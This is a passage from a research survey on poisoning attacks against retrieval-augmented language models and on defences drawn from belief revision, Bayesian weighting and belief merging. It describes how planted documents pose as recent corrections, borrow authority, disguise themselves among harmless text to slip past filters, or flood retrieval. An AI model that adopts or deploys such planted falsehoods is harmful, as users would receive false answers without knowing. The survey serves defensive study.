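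ToxicRAG, from September 2026, presents the false answer as a recent correction to what people used to believe. Lu and colleagues report success rates of 61% to 91%, but they tested only four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and ran each test once. ToxicRAG's lead of 0 to 11 points over the best earlier attack is therefore weak evidence that it is better. In the same set-up, the simpler version of CorruptRAG, an older attack, succeeded on only 28% to 58% of questions, far below the rates that Zhang and colleagues had measured. The success rate evidently depends on the model and the database as well as the attack.

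In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) went back to planting many documents, ten per question, and focused on getting past defences. Earlier planted texts resembled the question so closely that a simple filter could catch them. In their tests on three open-weight models, this filter held the older attacks' success rate below 12%. Their attack mixes false claims with harmless material to avoid that resemblance. On HotpotQA, its success rate averaged over seven defences was 61.8% against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5. It did much worse on the other two collections, where the averages for the open-weight models ranged from about 25% to 35%. The documents are also partly garbled, so a human editor would probably notice them even if software didn't.

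| Attack | Source | Planted per question | Models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Zou and colleagues | 5 | Eight, including GPT-4 | 88–99% |
| CorruptRAG | Zhang and colleagues | 1 | Four GPT models | 84–98% |
| AuthChain | *One Shot Dominance* | 1 | Six, including GPT-4o | 74–90% |
| ToxicRAG | Lu and colleagues | 1 | Four small open-weight models | 61–91% |
| CamoDocs | Jung and colleagues | 10 | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55–62% on HotpotQA, averaged over seven defences |

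The first four rows describe systems without a dedicated defence, so the lower figures in the last row don't mean that CamoDocs is a weaker attack.

### Why claims to be newer or more authoritative work

*One Shot Dominance* includes a test that isolates the effect of claims of authority and recency fairly well. The researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without documents, and assumed that later GPT models knew the answers too. They then mixed false documents with honest ones. When the false documents made no such claims, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 17.9% of the time if half the documents were honest, and 2.5% of the time if three quarters were. Adding the claims raised these rates to 55.5% and 46.1%.

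Attackers make these documents look like genuine updates. To accept the page about Matt Garman, a model has to be willing to accept some documents that contradict both its own knowledge and older pages.

A claim of recent change also weakens the honest documents as evidence. Suppose that a page reports a change last month, and that nine older pages give the previous answer. The older pages would give that answer whether or not the change had happened, so

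P(older pages | change) ≈ P(older pages | no change),

and the nine pages barely affect the odds. Only documents written after the supposed change can refute it, along with general knowledge about what can change at all. Whether models reason in this way is another matter. Lu and colleagues caution that their results don't establish why a model prefers one claim to another.

AuthChain's results are in some tension with *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, which found that scientific references had no effect or a slightly negative one. That paper used real web pages on contested questions, whereas AuthChain targets settled facts. AuthChain also combines claimed authority with recent dates, so the dates may account for most of the effect.

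Better presentation can also help honest documents. *One Shot Dominance* rewrote honest documents to cover every part of the question, and average accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.1% with half the documents poisoned. A document that answers the question completely is more persuasive whether it is true or false, so completeness is a poor test of truth.

### Feasibility outside the laboratory

The size of a database offers little protection if the system ranks texts only by their similarity to the question. Zou and colleagues repeated their attack on a copy of Wikipedia divided into 21 million passages, and it still succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions. As evidence that attackers could insert text into such a database, they cite a 2023 study of poisoned training data, which estimated that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Such edits matter most for systems that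 work from a stored copy, since volunteers may soon revert them on the live site.

Much less is known about the open web. The attack experiments used stored collections, and Lu and colleagues avoided submitting anything to a public search engine or a commercial system. Search engines can also rank pages partly by a site's reputation, so a new page on an unknown site may never reach the top results, however closely it matches the question. The experiments don't estimate how much effort it would take to get it there. *One Shot Dominance* lists attacks on company databases with strict access controls as untested.

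The evidence in the attack papers comes from laboratory experiments, not from confirmed attacks on live systems in 2025 or 2026. Google's advice to put glue on pizza shows that a deployed system can repeat a bad page, but that was an ordinary error, not a planted answer. The lack of documented attacks is weak reassurance, because an attack that changes the answer to only one question is hard to notice, and the person who gets the false answer may never learn that it was false.

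### Injected and useful honest documents

To judge how well any rule resists these attacks, we need to know how many of the k retrieved documents are injected (k′) and how many are honest and support the correct answer (h). The remaining k − k′ − h documents are honest but don't help answer the question.

It is easy to overestimate how many honest passages a planted document has to compete with. Zhang and colleagues examined the top five results for 50 Natural Questions queries, with no attack under way, and most queries had fewer than three useful texts. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the Natural Questions database contained 115 to 127 honest passages for 100 questions. That is an average of just over one per question, so a single planted document could make up about half the relevant evidence.

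Many defences, including *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the retrieved documents. Jung and colleagues plant ten documents per question, which is enough to break this assumption for RobustRAG, a defence with a proved guarantee. Even when the assumption holds, more documents may support the attacker's answer than the right one. Suppose a system retrieves ten documents, of which three are planted, two contain the right answer and five are irrelevant. The attacker controls less than half of the context but wins a count of answers by three to two. A simple count gives the right answer only if h, the number of documents containing it, is larger than k′, the number planted.

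In the *One Shot Dominance* test, GPT-4o did worse than it would have by counting the documents on each side. It often gave the answer in the false documents even though honest ones outnumbered them three to one. But counting fails easily in the update case, where there may be only one honest document (h = 1) and a single planted page is enough for a tie.

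## Should new information replace what the model already believes?

Counting documents doesn't account for what the model knew before reading them. Since the 1980s, logicians have studied how a reasoner should change its beliefs when a new statement contradicts them. In their best-known theory, the reasoner always accepts the new statement, which gives the right result in the Amazon example but the wrong one in the Everest example. Later theories allow the reasoner to reject a new statement because of its existing beliefs, but they don't settle how much evidence should overturn that rejection. Bayes' rule does, if someone can supply the probabilities it requires.

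### The AGM theory and the success postulate

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, gave the field its standard theory, which researchers call AGM after their initials. It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn means "all the logical consequences of". This is an idealization, because such a set is infinite, as Almeida and Casals note in *From Doyle to AGM* (2026). The theory has three operations:

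- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

The reasoner first gives up ¬p and then adds p. In the mountain case, K contains "Everest is the highest mountain" and "only one mountain is the highest", and p is the planted claim that Fuji is the highest. The two old beliefs together imply ¬p, so the reasoner must give up at least one of them. In AGM, the reasoner finds the largest subsets of K that don't imply ¬p, selects the best of them, and keeps the beliefs that the selected subsets share. The selection can be based on entrenchment, which ranks beliefs by how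 reluctant the reasoner is to give them up. The belief that only one mountain is the highest is presumably more entrenched, so the reasoner gives up the belief about Everest and answers Fuji.

Ranking Everest higher would not help. The reasoner would then give up the belief that only one mountain is the highest, and would end up with two highest mountains. Entrenchment settles what makes way for the new statement, but the statement always gets in. That follows from one of the six basic postulates for revision:

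| Postulate | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result contains all its own consequences |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The reasoner accepts the new statement |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | Revision adds nothing that simple expansion would not |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If nothing contradicts p, the reasoner just adds it |
| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | The result contains no contradiction unless p is one |
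| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, K * p = K * q | Wording makes no difference |

A model succeeds by always trusting the document. When documents arrive one at a time, this rule also means that the last one determines the answer. If nine pages give Everest as the answer and a tenth then gives Fuji, a model following the rule answers Fuji.

### Letting old beliefs refuse the newcomer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls Success the most controversial of the six postulates, because a reasoner may reasonably find some statements too implausible to accept. Hansson's *A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision* (1999) brought together theories that drop Success and give a statement no special priority for being new.

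David Makinson, one of the three founders of AGM, proposed a simple version in 1997 called screened revision. The reasoner has a set of core beliefs that it never revises. It accepts a new statement only if the statement is consistent with the core, and then revises its other beliefs as usual. If the core includes the belief about Everest, the reasoner rejects the planted page. But if the core includes the belief about Jassy, it also rejects the page about Garman. If the core leaves out beliefs about company executives, the reasoner accepts the page about Garman, but also a planted page that names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. The logic doesn't determine which beliefs belong in the core, so someone has to choose them.

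Credibility-limited revision tests the incoming statement instead. The reasoner revises by p if p belongs to a set of credible statements, and otherwise changes nothing. For example, *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) defines operators that ignore any input that would destabilize the reasoner's beliefs. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) describes a more cautious variant with a middle level of credibility, at which the reasoner rejects the new statement but also drops the beliefs that contradict it. A system that treated the Fuji page this way would say that it didn't know the highest mountain, so the attacker would have removed a correct answer without planting another.

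In selective revision, a reasoner accepts only part of a statement. If a page claims that Fuji is a volcano in Japan and the highest mountain in the world, the reasoner could accept the first claim and reject the second. This would help with planted pages that mix true and false claims, if the system could tell which parts to accept.

Semi-revision accepts a new statement only if it has more "epistemic value" than the beliefs it contradicts. This comes closest to what a retrieval system needs, but it requires a way to measure that value. It also matters whether refused evidence can add up. Under credibility-limited revision, a refused page has no effect on later decisions, so a hundred independent reports of a new chief executive, if each is refused, have no more effect than one.

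### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule lets evidence add up. For two rival answers,

odds after reading = odds before reading × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ.

Each likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of finding that document if Everest is right, divided by the probability of finding it if Fuji is right. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the documents are independent, meaning that once we know the right answer, knowing the content of one document doesn't help us predict the content of another.

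Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, derive the ratio from the source's reliability r and the chance ν that, when the source is wrong, it gives this particular wrong answer:

LR = r / ((1 − r) × ν).

A source that is right 80% of the time and has only one wrong answer available has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If its mistakes were spread evenly over ten wrong mountains, the ratio would be 40, because it would rarely name any particular one by mistake. An attacker chooses which mountain to name, so a planted page shouldn't get this higher ratio. Accepting a claim outright means treating its source as 100% reliable. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) points out that no later evidence can change the mind of a Bayesian who does this.

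Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to Everest and 0.05 to Fuji before it sees any sources. The odds for Everest are then 19 to 1. Three honest documents supporting Everest, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, multiply the odds by 64, to 1,216 to 1. If the system treats injected documents supporting Fuji as independent and of the same quality, each one divides the odds by 4. After five, Everest is still slightly ahead, at 1.2 to 1, but a sixth puts Fuji ahead at 3.4 to 1. The model's own knowledge counts for only about as much as two documents, which together would change the odds by a factor of 16.

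The mistake is to treat six pages by one author as six witnesses. Kawada and Kellis note that when two sources are perfectly correlated, a rational reasoner ignores the second. A system usually can't tell which pages share an author, but it can allow for the possibility. Let f be the probability that, if Everest is right, one author floods the system with pages naming Fuji. In a flood, those pages are certain to appear, in whatever number the attacker likes. So

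P(Fuji pages | Everest is right) ≥ f, and P(Fuji pages | Fuji is right) ≤ 1.

The combined ratio in favor of Fuji therefore can't exceed 1/f. With f at 5%, the cap is 20, and the odds for Everest can't fall below 1,216/20, or about 61 to 1. The last column below is based on the assumption most favorable to the attacker, that the Fuji pages would certainly appear if Fuji were right. The combined ratio for n pages is then 1/(0.95 × 4⁻ⁿ + 0.05).

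| Injected documents | Odds for Everest if they count as independent | Odds for Everest with a 5% chance of flooding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 304 to 1 | 350 to 1 |
| 3 | 19 to 1 | 79 to 1 |
| 5 | 1.2 to 1 | 62 to 1 |
| 6 | 1 to 3.4 | 61 to 1 |
| 10 | 1 to 862 | 61 to 1 |

The 5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the system assigns flooding a 1% chance, the cap rises to 100 and Everest's lead can shrink to 12 to 1. At 0.1%, the lead can shrink to 1.2 to 1.

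The calculation also assumes that the three Everest pages are genuine, which the system doesn't know. If it separately allows for a 5% chance that somebody flooded it with Everest pages, the three pages together contribute a factor of about 15 instead of 64, and the worst-case odds are about 15 to 1.

The ratio of 4 also has to come from somewhere. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that asking a language model directly for the log of the likelihood ratio produced inflated weights that often pointed in the wrong direction. Asking separately how typical the evidence would be under each outcome worked better.

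The weakest assumption is that the retriever returns any honest documents. Planted pages can fill all of its top five places, as they nearly did in the PoisonedRAG experiments. Without honest documents, the odds start at 19 to 1 and can fall to 19 to 20, which puts Fuji slightly ahead. The cap still helps a little, since the attacker needs five pages instead of three to take the lead. But the odds are then nearly even, so a system that can decline to answer probably should.

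Language models don't seem to weigh evidence this way on their own. Kawada and Kellis gave nine open-weight models arithmetic problems along with an answer proposed by a user or a tool, and measured how much weight the models gave their initial leanings. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1, but the models' weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. The weight is an exponent on the odds. At 0.4, odds of 19 to 1 count as only about 3 to 1, so a single document with a ratio of 4 overturns them. All nine models gave their own leanings even less weight when the proposal came from a tool than from a user.

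Models also discount repetition inconsistently. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models one document on each side of a question and then added more. Llama-3.1-70B gave paraphrases of the same document less extra weight than it gave distinct documents, which is roughly what the cap requires. Smaller models were sometimes swayed more by the paraphrases.

### What a strong prior costs

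The same formula preserves the model's outdated belief about Jassy as readily as its correct belief about Everest. If the model is 95% sure that Jassy runs Amazon Web Services, one page naming Garman, with a ratio of 4, leaves the odds at 4.75 to 1 in favor of Jassy. Correcting the model would take three independent pages, or five with the allowance for flooding. If the system also retrieved three old pages naming Jassy and counted them like the honest Everest pages, no number of new pages could correct the model.

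Two changes make the calculation more sensible. Older pages are weak evidence against a recent change, so those written while Jassy held the post should have a ratio close to 1. The model's confidence should also be treated as applying to the date its training data ended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes revision, which responds to new information about the world, from updating, which responds to a change in the world. Attaching a time to each sentence is one way to handle updating, since "Jassy in 2020" and "Garman in 2024" don't conflict. In the Bayesian version, suppose there is a 30% chance that the post has changed hands since the training data ended. The probability that Jassy still holds it is then 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, which gives odds of 2 to 1. If Garman is the only alternative, one page is enough to put him ahead by 2 to 1. But one planted page about OpenAI's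 chief executive would also be enough to put a false name ahead.

How readily a system should give way therefore depends on how often its documents are right. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove that no fixed rule can be best everywhere. If a fraction π of the answers in the context are right, any rule that ignores π has an expected score of

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0),

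which is a straight line. The best achievable score is a curve that lies on or above every such line. Their own system has the operator state π, and shifts the log-odds of the document's answer accordingly. They tested it on questions whose supporting facts they had left intact, removed, falsified or contradicted, with one context in four intact. Using a Qwen model, it scored 45.3 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), against 29.4 for the best existing method.

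The system did worse where the model knew little. On housing law questions, which the model alone got wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for simply reading the documents. Because π is an average over many questions, it doesn't protect a single question that an attacker has targeted.

Pham Van and Tran also show that the size of the disagreement between a model and its context doesn't indicate which is right. The AdaCAD method pushes the model harder toward the context as the disagreement grows. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly by itself, the model answered 69.7% incorrectly when given a falsified context with AdaCAD, compared with 19.9% without it.

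### Is a model's stated confidence good enough to be the prior?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 95% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.95. Researchers often measure expected calibration error, the average gap between the two. But a small error doesn't guarantee a useful prior. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy has no calibration error, but gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. When new information contradicted its answers, such a model would defend one it half remembered as firmly as one it knew well.

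Stated confidence has both problems. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model's average confidence was about 0.93 when it was right and 0.84 when it was wrong. Answers with a confidence of at least 0.7 were right only 24% of the time. Special training raised that to 78%, but answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were also right only 78% of the time, though there were only 57 of them. Converting confidence to odds magnifies this error. A confidence of 0.95 gives odds of 19 to 1, while an accuracy of 78% gives about 3.5 to 1, which a single planted page would overturn if the system counted it as independent.

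Stronger models generally do better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random while stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, but five models scored worse than random guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. The questions included spatial puzzles and unknowable facts, so the scores are only indirect evidence about ordinary recall.

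Calibration on one kind of question is a poor guide to calibration on another. Pham Van and Tran's system had an average calibration error of about 3 percentage points on their own benchmark, but on ClashEval it gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a bigger gap on 87 open mathematical conjectures. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of resolving them at 62% on average, but resolved 10%. Predicting success at research is very different from recalling a capital city, but both results are reasons to check a system's calibration on the kinds of questions it will be asked.

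It also matters when the model is asked what it believes. Chen and colleagues had the model state its own answer with the document already in view, and acknowledge that this answer isn't context-free. Pham Van and Tran had the model write notes on what it knew before it answered, sampling several times to see which facts it repeated consistently. They gave Qwen wrong context on questions it could answer without documents. It got 8.2% right with an ordinary prompt that allowed it to use its own knowledge, and 67.0% right with the notes.

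Some signals are better than the confidence a model states. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combined a model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning, which cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error on a set of scientific claims from 23.5 to 12.9 percentage points. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal states contained well-calibrated information about accuracy that was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Reading this information requires access to those internal states, which companies rarely give to outside users. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) compares the probability a model assigns to the same claim under factual and non-factual conditions. This improved calibration, but it was poor at separating true claims from false ones in languages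 with little training data.

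## How do belief-merging rules combine conflicting sources?

Bayes' rule needs a probability for every source, but a retrieval system seldom has good ones. Belief merging, a branch of logic that grew out of the AGM theory, combines conflicting sources into one consistent set of beliefs without using probabilities. For a question with a single answer, such as which mountain is highest, its standard rules do little more than count votes. They do more when the sources make several claims that depend on one another.

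### Bases, profiles and constraints

A belief base K is the set of statements from one source, written in logic. A profile E = {K₁, …, Kₙ} collects the bases of all the sources. It keeps duplicates, so two sources with identical bases count as two. The integrity constraint μ is a statement that the result must satisfy, whatever the sources contain. A merging operator Δ takes a profile and a constraint and returns one merged base, Δμ(E). In the mountain case, each retrieved page is a base containing one claim, and μ is "exactly one mountain is the highest". The model's closed-book answer can be another base.

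*Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) lists nine postulates, called the IC (integrity constraints) postulates, that a reasonable merging operator should satisfy.

| Postulate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| IC0 | The result satisfies the constraint |
| IC1 | If the constraint is consistent, so is the result |
| IC2 | If the sources and the constraint don't conflict, the result is everything they assert together |
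| IC3 | Wording makes no difference |
| IC4 | Between two sources that both respect the constraint, the operator favors neither |
| IC5 | If two groups, merged separately, share some outcomes, the combined group accepts those outcomes |
| IC6 | In that case, the combined group accepts no others |
| IC7 | A winning outcome still wins if a tighter constraint removes some of its rivals |
| IC8 | If any winner survives the tighter constraint, no former loser joins it |

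IC5 and IC6 matter most below. Together they require that

Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) ≡ Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂)

whenever the right-hand side is consistent. The symbol ⊔ means pooling two profiles without dropping duplicates.

AGM revision is a special case of merging. If the profile holds only the reasoner's own base and the new document is the constraint, any operator that satisfies the nine postulates performs AGM revision, and the document overrides the base wherever they conflict. Moving the document from the constraint to the profile removes that priority.

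### Merging by distance

The best-known operators select the possible situation that is closest overall to the sources. Logicians call a possible situation a world, and in each world every basic statement is either true or false. The calculation has four steps.

1. Measure the distance between two worlds. The Hamming distance is the number of statements on which they differ. The drastic distance is 0 if the worlds are identical and 1 otherwise.
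2. Measure the distance from a world ω to a base K. This is the distance from ω to the nearest world that K allows, so it is 0 if K allows ω itself.
3. Combine a world's distances to all the bases into one score. The operator can add them up (sum), take the largest (max), or use leximax, which sorts them from largest to smallest and compares the sorted lists entry by entry, as a dictionary orders words.
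4. Among the worlds that satisfy μ, keep those with the lowest score.

*The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2007) illustrates this with three friends planning a holiday. The friends have goals instead of beliefs, but the arithmetic is the same. Marie would accept a long holiday with both seaside and mountains, a short one in the mountains, or a short one at home. Alain wants a long holiday at the seaside or a short one in the mountains. Pierre wants a long one at the seaside or a short one at home. No constraint rules out any outcome. The table gives the Hamming distance from each outcome to each friend's goals.

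| Outcome | Marie | Alain | Pierre | Sum | Max | Sorted for leximax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, at home | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | **1** | **1, 0, 0** |
| Short, mountains | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** | **1** | **1, 0, 0** |
| Short, seaside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **1** | 1, 1, 1 |
| Short, both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Long, at home | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **1** | 1, 1, 1 |
| Long, mountains | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2, 1, 1 |
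| Long, seaside | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | **1** | **1, 0, 0** |
| Long, both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **1** | 1, 1, 0 |

The sum keeps three outcomes, and here leximax keeps the same three. One of them, the long seaside holiday, isn't among Marie's goals. She could have excluded it by misreporting those goals, so this operator isn't strategy-proof. Max keeps six of the eight outcomes. It can't distinguish a long seaside holiday from a short one, although the long one suits Alain and Pierre better and Marie no worse. The sum and leximax satisfy all nine postulates with any distance, but max doesn't.

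In the mountain case, any two different answers are equally far apart, so the sum and leximax rules both pick the answer that the most sources give. Under the max rule, if any two sources disagree, all mountains tie, including those that no source named.

When claims are logically linked, a separate majority vote on each one can produce a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the example of three judges in a contract case. The defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade an action and the defendant took it. One judge accepts both points, one accepts only the first and one accepts only the second. A majority therefore accepts each point, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable. Merging can't return this contradiction if μ contains the legal rule. However, with the Hamming distance and the sum, each judge's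 complete opinion has a total distance of 4 and the only other lawful combination has 5, so the three opinions tie and the operator leaves the case undecided.

### Merging by keeping statements

Formula-based operators work on the statements themselves. They pool the statements from all sources and look for maximal consistent subsets. The statements in such a subset are consistent with one another and with μ, and adding any other pooled statement would create a contradiction. The operator C1 accepts only what follows from every one of these subsets. C4 uses only the subsets with the most statements.

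Suppose the three friends learn that their holiday must be long and can't include the seaside. This rules out a request all three had made, for a long holiday if and only if it was at the seaside. Marie's "if long, then mountains" and Alain's "either seaside or mountains, not both" now each imply a mountain holiday, which contradicts Pierre's "no mountains". C1 finds two maximal subsets, one implying mountains and the other ruling them out, and doesn't choose between them. C4 keeps the subset with two statements and concludes that the friends should go to the mountains.

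Pooling discards the record of who asserted what. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four experts assess vaccines for people over 65. Two say that vaccines A and B work. A third says that A doesn't work but D does. The fourth says that A works and that C works if B does. Three of the four experts say A works, yet C1 yields no conclusion about A, since one maximal subset contains "A works" and the other "A doesn't work". C4 doesn't help either, because both subsets contain four statements once duplicates are removed.

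One remedy is to treat everything an expert asserts as a single long statement. C4 then keeps the three mutually compatible experts and accepts that A works, but it drops the third expert's uncontested claim about D. Everaere and colleagues point out that this version of C4 is the same operator as the drastic distance with the sum. Similarly, a retrieval system that splits pages into sentences can keep the true parts of a page that contains one error, but it may lose count of how many pages support each claim. The result can also depend on how it splits the pages, which violates IC3.

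### Majority and compromise

An operator is a majority operator if, besides the nine postulates, it satisfies

(Maj) for some n, Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂ⁿ) ⊨ Δμ(E₂),

where E₂ⁿ is n copies of E₂ and ⊨ means "implies". In words, enough copies of any group will impose that group's view. The sum gives a majority operator with any distance. Leximax gives an arbitration operator, which looks for a middle course that leaves no source too far from the result.

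Konieczny and Pino Pérez compare the sum and leximax rules using an example of four co-owners of a block of flats, who are deciding whether to build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more will raise the rent. Two owners want all three whatever the rent, the third wants nothing built and no increase, and the fourth wants the court and the car park without an increase. Under the sum rule, the result is to build everything and raise the rent, which has a total distance of 5 but is 4 away from the third owner's wishes. Under leximax, the result is to build either the court alone or the car park alone. Both options have a total distance of 6, but neither is more than 2 away from any owner's wishes.

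Nobody had asked for the court alone, so the merged result was one that no source had proposed. That may be acceptable for a shared budget, but it is harder to defend for facts. Konieczny and Pino Pérez observe that if several doctors recommend different treatments, it seems better to choose one than to blend them. They describe disjunctive operators, which choose only among outcomes that at least one source allows, provided some source is compatible with the constraint.

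Some rules disregard repetition altogether. A rule is majority-independent if

Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂ⁿ) ≡ Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) for every n.

C1 has this property, but in Konieczny and Pino Pérez's comparison it fails IC3, IC6 and IC8. No operator can have the property and satisfy all nine postulates. Suppose that in the mountain case μ allows only Everest and Fuji, and one page supports each. Under IC4, the operator can't favor either page, so both answers stay open. A second Fuji page, merged by itself, gives Fuji. These two results have Fuji in common, so by IC5 and IC6 the three pages together must give only Fuji, which means that repeating a page has changed the answer.

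The proof also covers arbitration operators. Leximax, for example, protects a minority view only when a compromise is available, and there is no compromise between the answers "Everest" and "Fuji".

### When does merging find the truth?

The postulates don't mention truth. *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*, by Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, distinguishes two aims that resemble faithfulness and truth. The merged base should represent the sources as well as possible on the synthesis view, and identify the true state of the world on the epistemic view.

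Belief-merging rules start from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If jurors answer a yes/no question independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. With five such jurors, each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time.

Everaere and colleagues extend the theorem to any finite number of possible worlds and to sources that leave several of them open. They make three assumptions:

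- The sources are independent, in the same sense as the documents in the Bayesian calculation.
- The sources are homogeneous, meaning that each has the same probability of allowing any given world.
- The sources are reliable, in the sense that each is more likely to allow the true world than any particular false one. A source can meet this condition and still be wrong more than half the time.

Let p be the probability that a source allows the true world, and q the highest probability that it allows any particular false world. As the number of sources grows, the share allowing the true world approaches p, and the share allowing each false world approaches a value no higher than q. Since p is greater than q, the true world ends up with the most support.

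An operator that counts how many sources allow each world will therefore find the truth as the number of sources grows, and the drastic distance with the sum does this. The Hamming distance doesn't guarantee it with either the sum or leximax, because a false world can win by being close to many other false worlds. Suppose three yes/no statements are all true, so the true world is 111, and 28% of sources report 111 while 18% report each of 000, 001, 010 and 100. The truth is the most common report, but its average Hamming distance from the reports is 1.62, compared with 1.38 for 000. The sum therefore selects 000, and adding sources that report at the same rates makes this error more certain.

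The theorem concerns very large numbers of sources, so Everaere and colleagues also ran simulations. With 128 possible worlds and p at 0.9, the operator found the truth more than 90% of the time with 40 sources when q was 0.6, but needed 230 when q was 0.8 and 800 when q was 0.85. The gap between p and q mattered more than the value of either. A system that retrieves five or ten pages has far fewer sources, although it also needs fewer when only two or three answers are possible. The assumptions are the larger problem, because websites copy one another, which violates independence, and planted pages violate both independence and reliability.

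### Unknown and unequal reliability

Most merging operators give every source the same weight. Liberatore (2022), in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information*, argues that not knowing how reliable the sources are is different from knowing that they are equally reliable. Suppose two sources rate how unlikely three scenarios are. They give A ratings of 3 and 0, B ratings of 1 and 1, and C ratings of 0 and 3. With equal weights, B wins with the lowest total, 2. If we then learn that the first source is twice as reliable and double its ratings, B and C tie at 3. Learning more about the sources has left us unable to choose between B and C, which suggests that the assumption of equal weights added information we didn't have.

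Liberatore merges the sources under every possible set of positive weights and accepts only what holds under all of them. With the drastic distance, this gives the same result as treating each source as a single statement and keeping all the maximal consistent subsets. Konieczny and Pino Pérez had criticized operators based on such subsets for ignoring how claims are distributed among sources. Liberatore's result gives a reason to ignore this distribution when nothing is known about reliability, since one source could be more reliable than all the others together.

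The number of pages giving an answer then has no effect, whether they are copies or genuinely agree. If nine honest pages give Everest and one gives Fuji, the rule leaves both answers open. Liberatore shows that the rule doesn't generally satisfy IC8 and lists IC6 among the postulates it can satisfy. However, the three-page mountain example is a counterexample to IC6, because the rule leaves both answers open where IC6 requires Fuji alone.

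Partial knowledge of reliability changes the result. If there is a limit on how much more reliable one source can be than another, a large enough majority always wins. For example, if weights are whole numbers from 1 to 10, eleven pages that agree always outweigh one that disagrees. If one source is completely right but nobody knows which, Liberatore's method gives a disjunctive operator, which never combines the sources' claims into something that none of them allows.

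When the sources' weights are known, a system can use them directly. *Weighted Merging of Propositional Belief Bases* (Everaere, Fellah and colleagues) adapts the nine postulates and adds four about weights. Under one of these, if the merged result implies a source's claim, it still implies that claim after the source's weight is raised. Under another, the result implies the view of any source with a large enough weight, provided that view is compatible with the constraint.

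The simplest weighted operator multiplies each distance by the source's weight and adds up the results, so a source with a weight of 3 counts the same as three copies of it. With leximax, it can count for more. Everaere and colleagues merge three sources that each reject the same three statements with one source, of weight 3, that accepts them all. Leximax accepts two of the three statements, while the sum would leave all eight combinations of accepted and rejected statements tied. If the weight is raised to 4, leximax accepts all three.

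Merging by weighted sum picks the same answer as Bayes' rule when there are two rival answers, the sources are independent, and each source's weight is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The model's own knowledge can be included as a source whose weight is the logarithm of its prior odds. The postulates constrain how an operator uses the weights, but the weights still have to be estimated.

### From prose to logic

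Belief merging has rarely been used with language models so far. The clearest example is a system for summarizing film reviews, which Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) describe in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. They built it because models tend to understate disagreement when they summarize conflicting opinions. In their data, critics held opposing views on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films.

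In one system, a language model first reads each review and records whether it is positive or negative about each of seven aspects, such as plot, script and pacing. These records are the belief bases. A distance-based operator merges them, averaging the results if several combinations tie. A second model then turns the merged records into sentences and the sentences into a summary, but plays no part in settling the disagreements.

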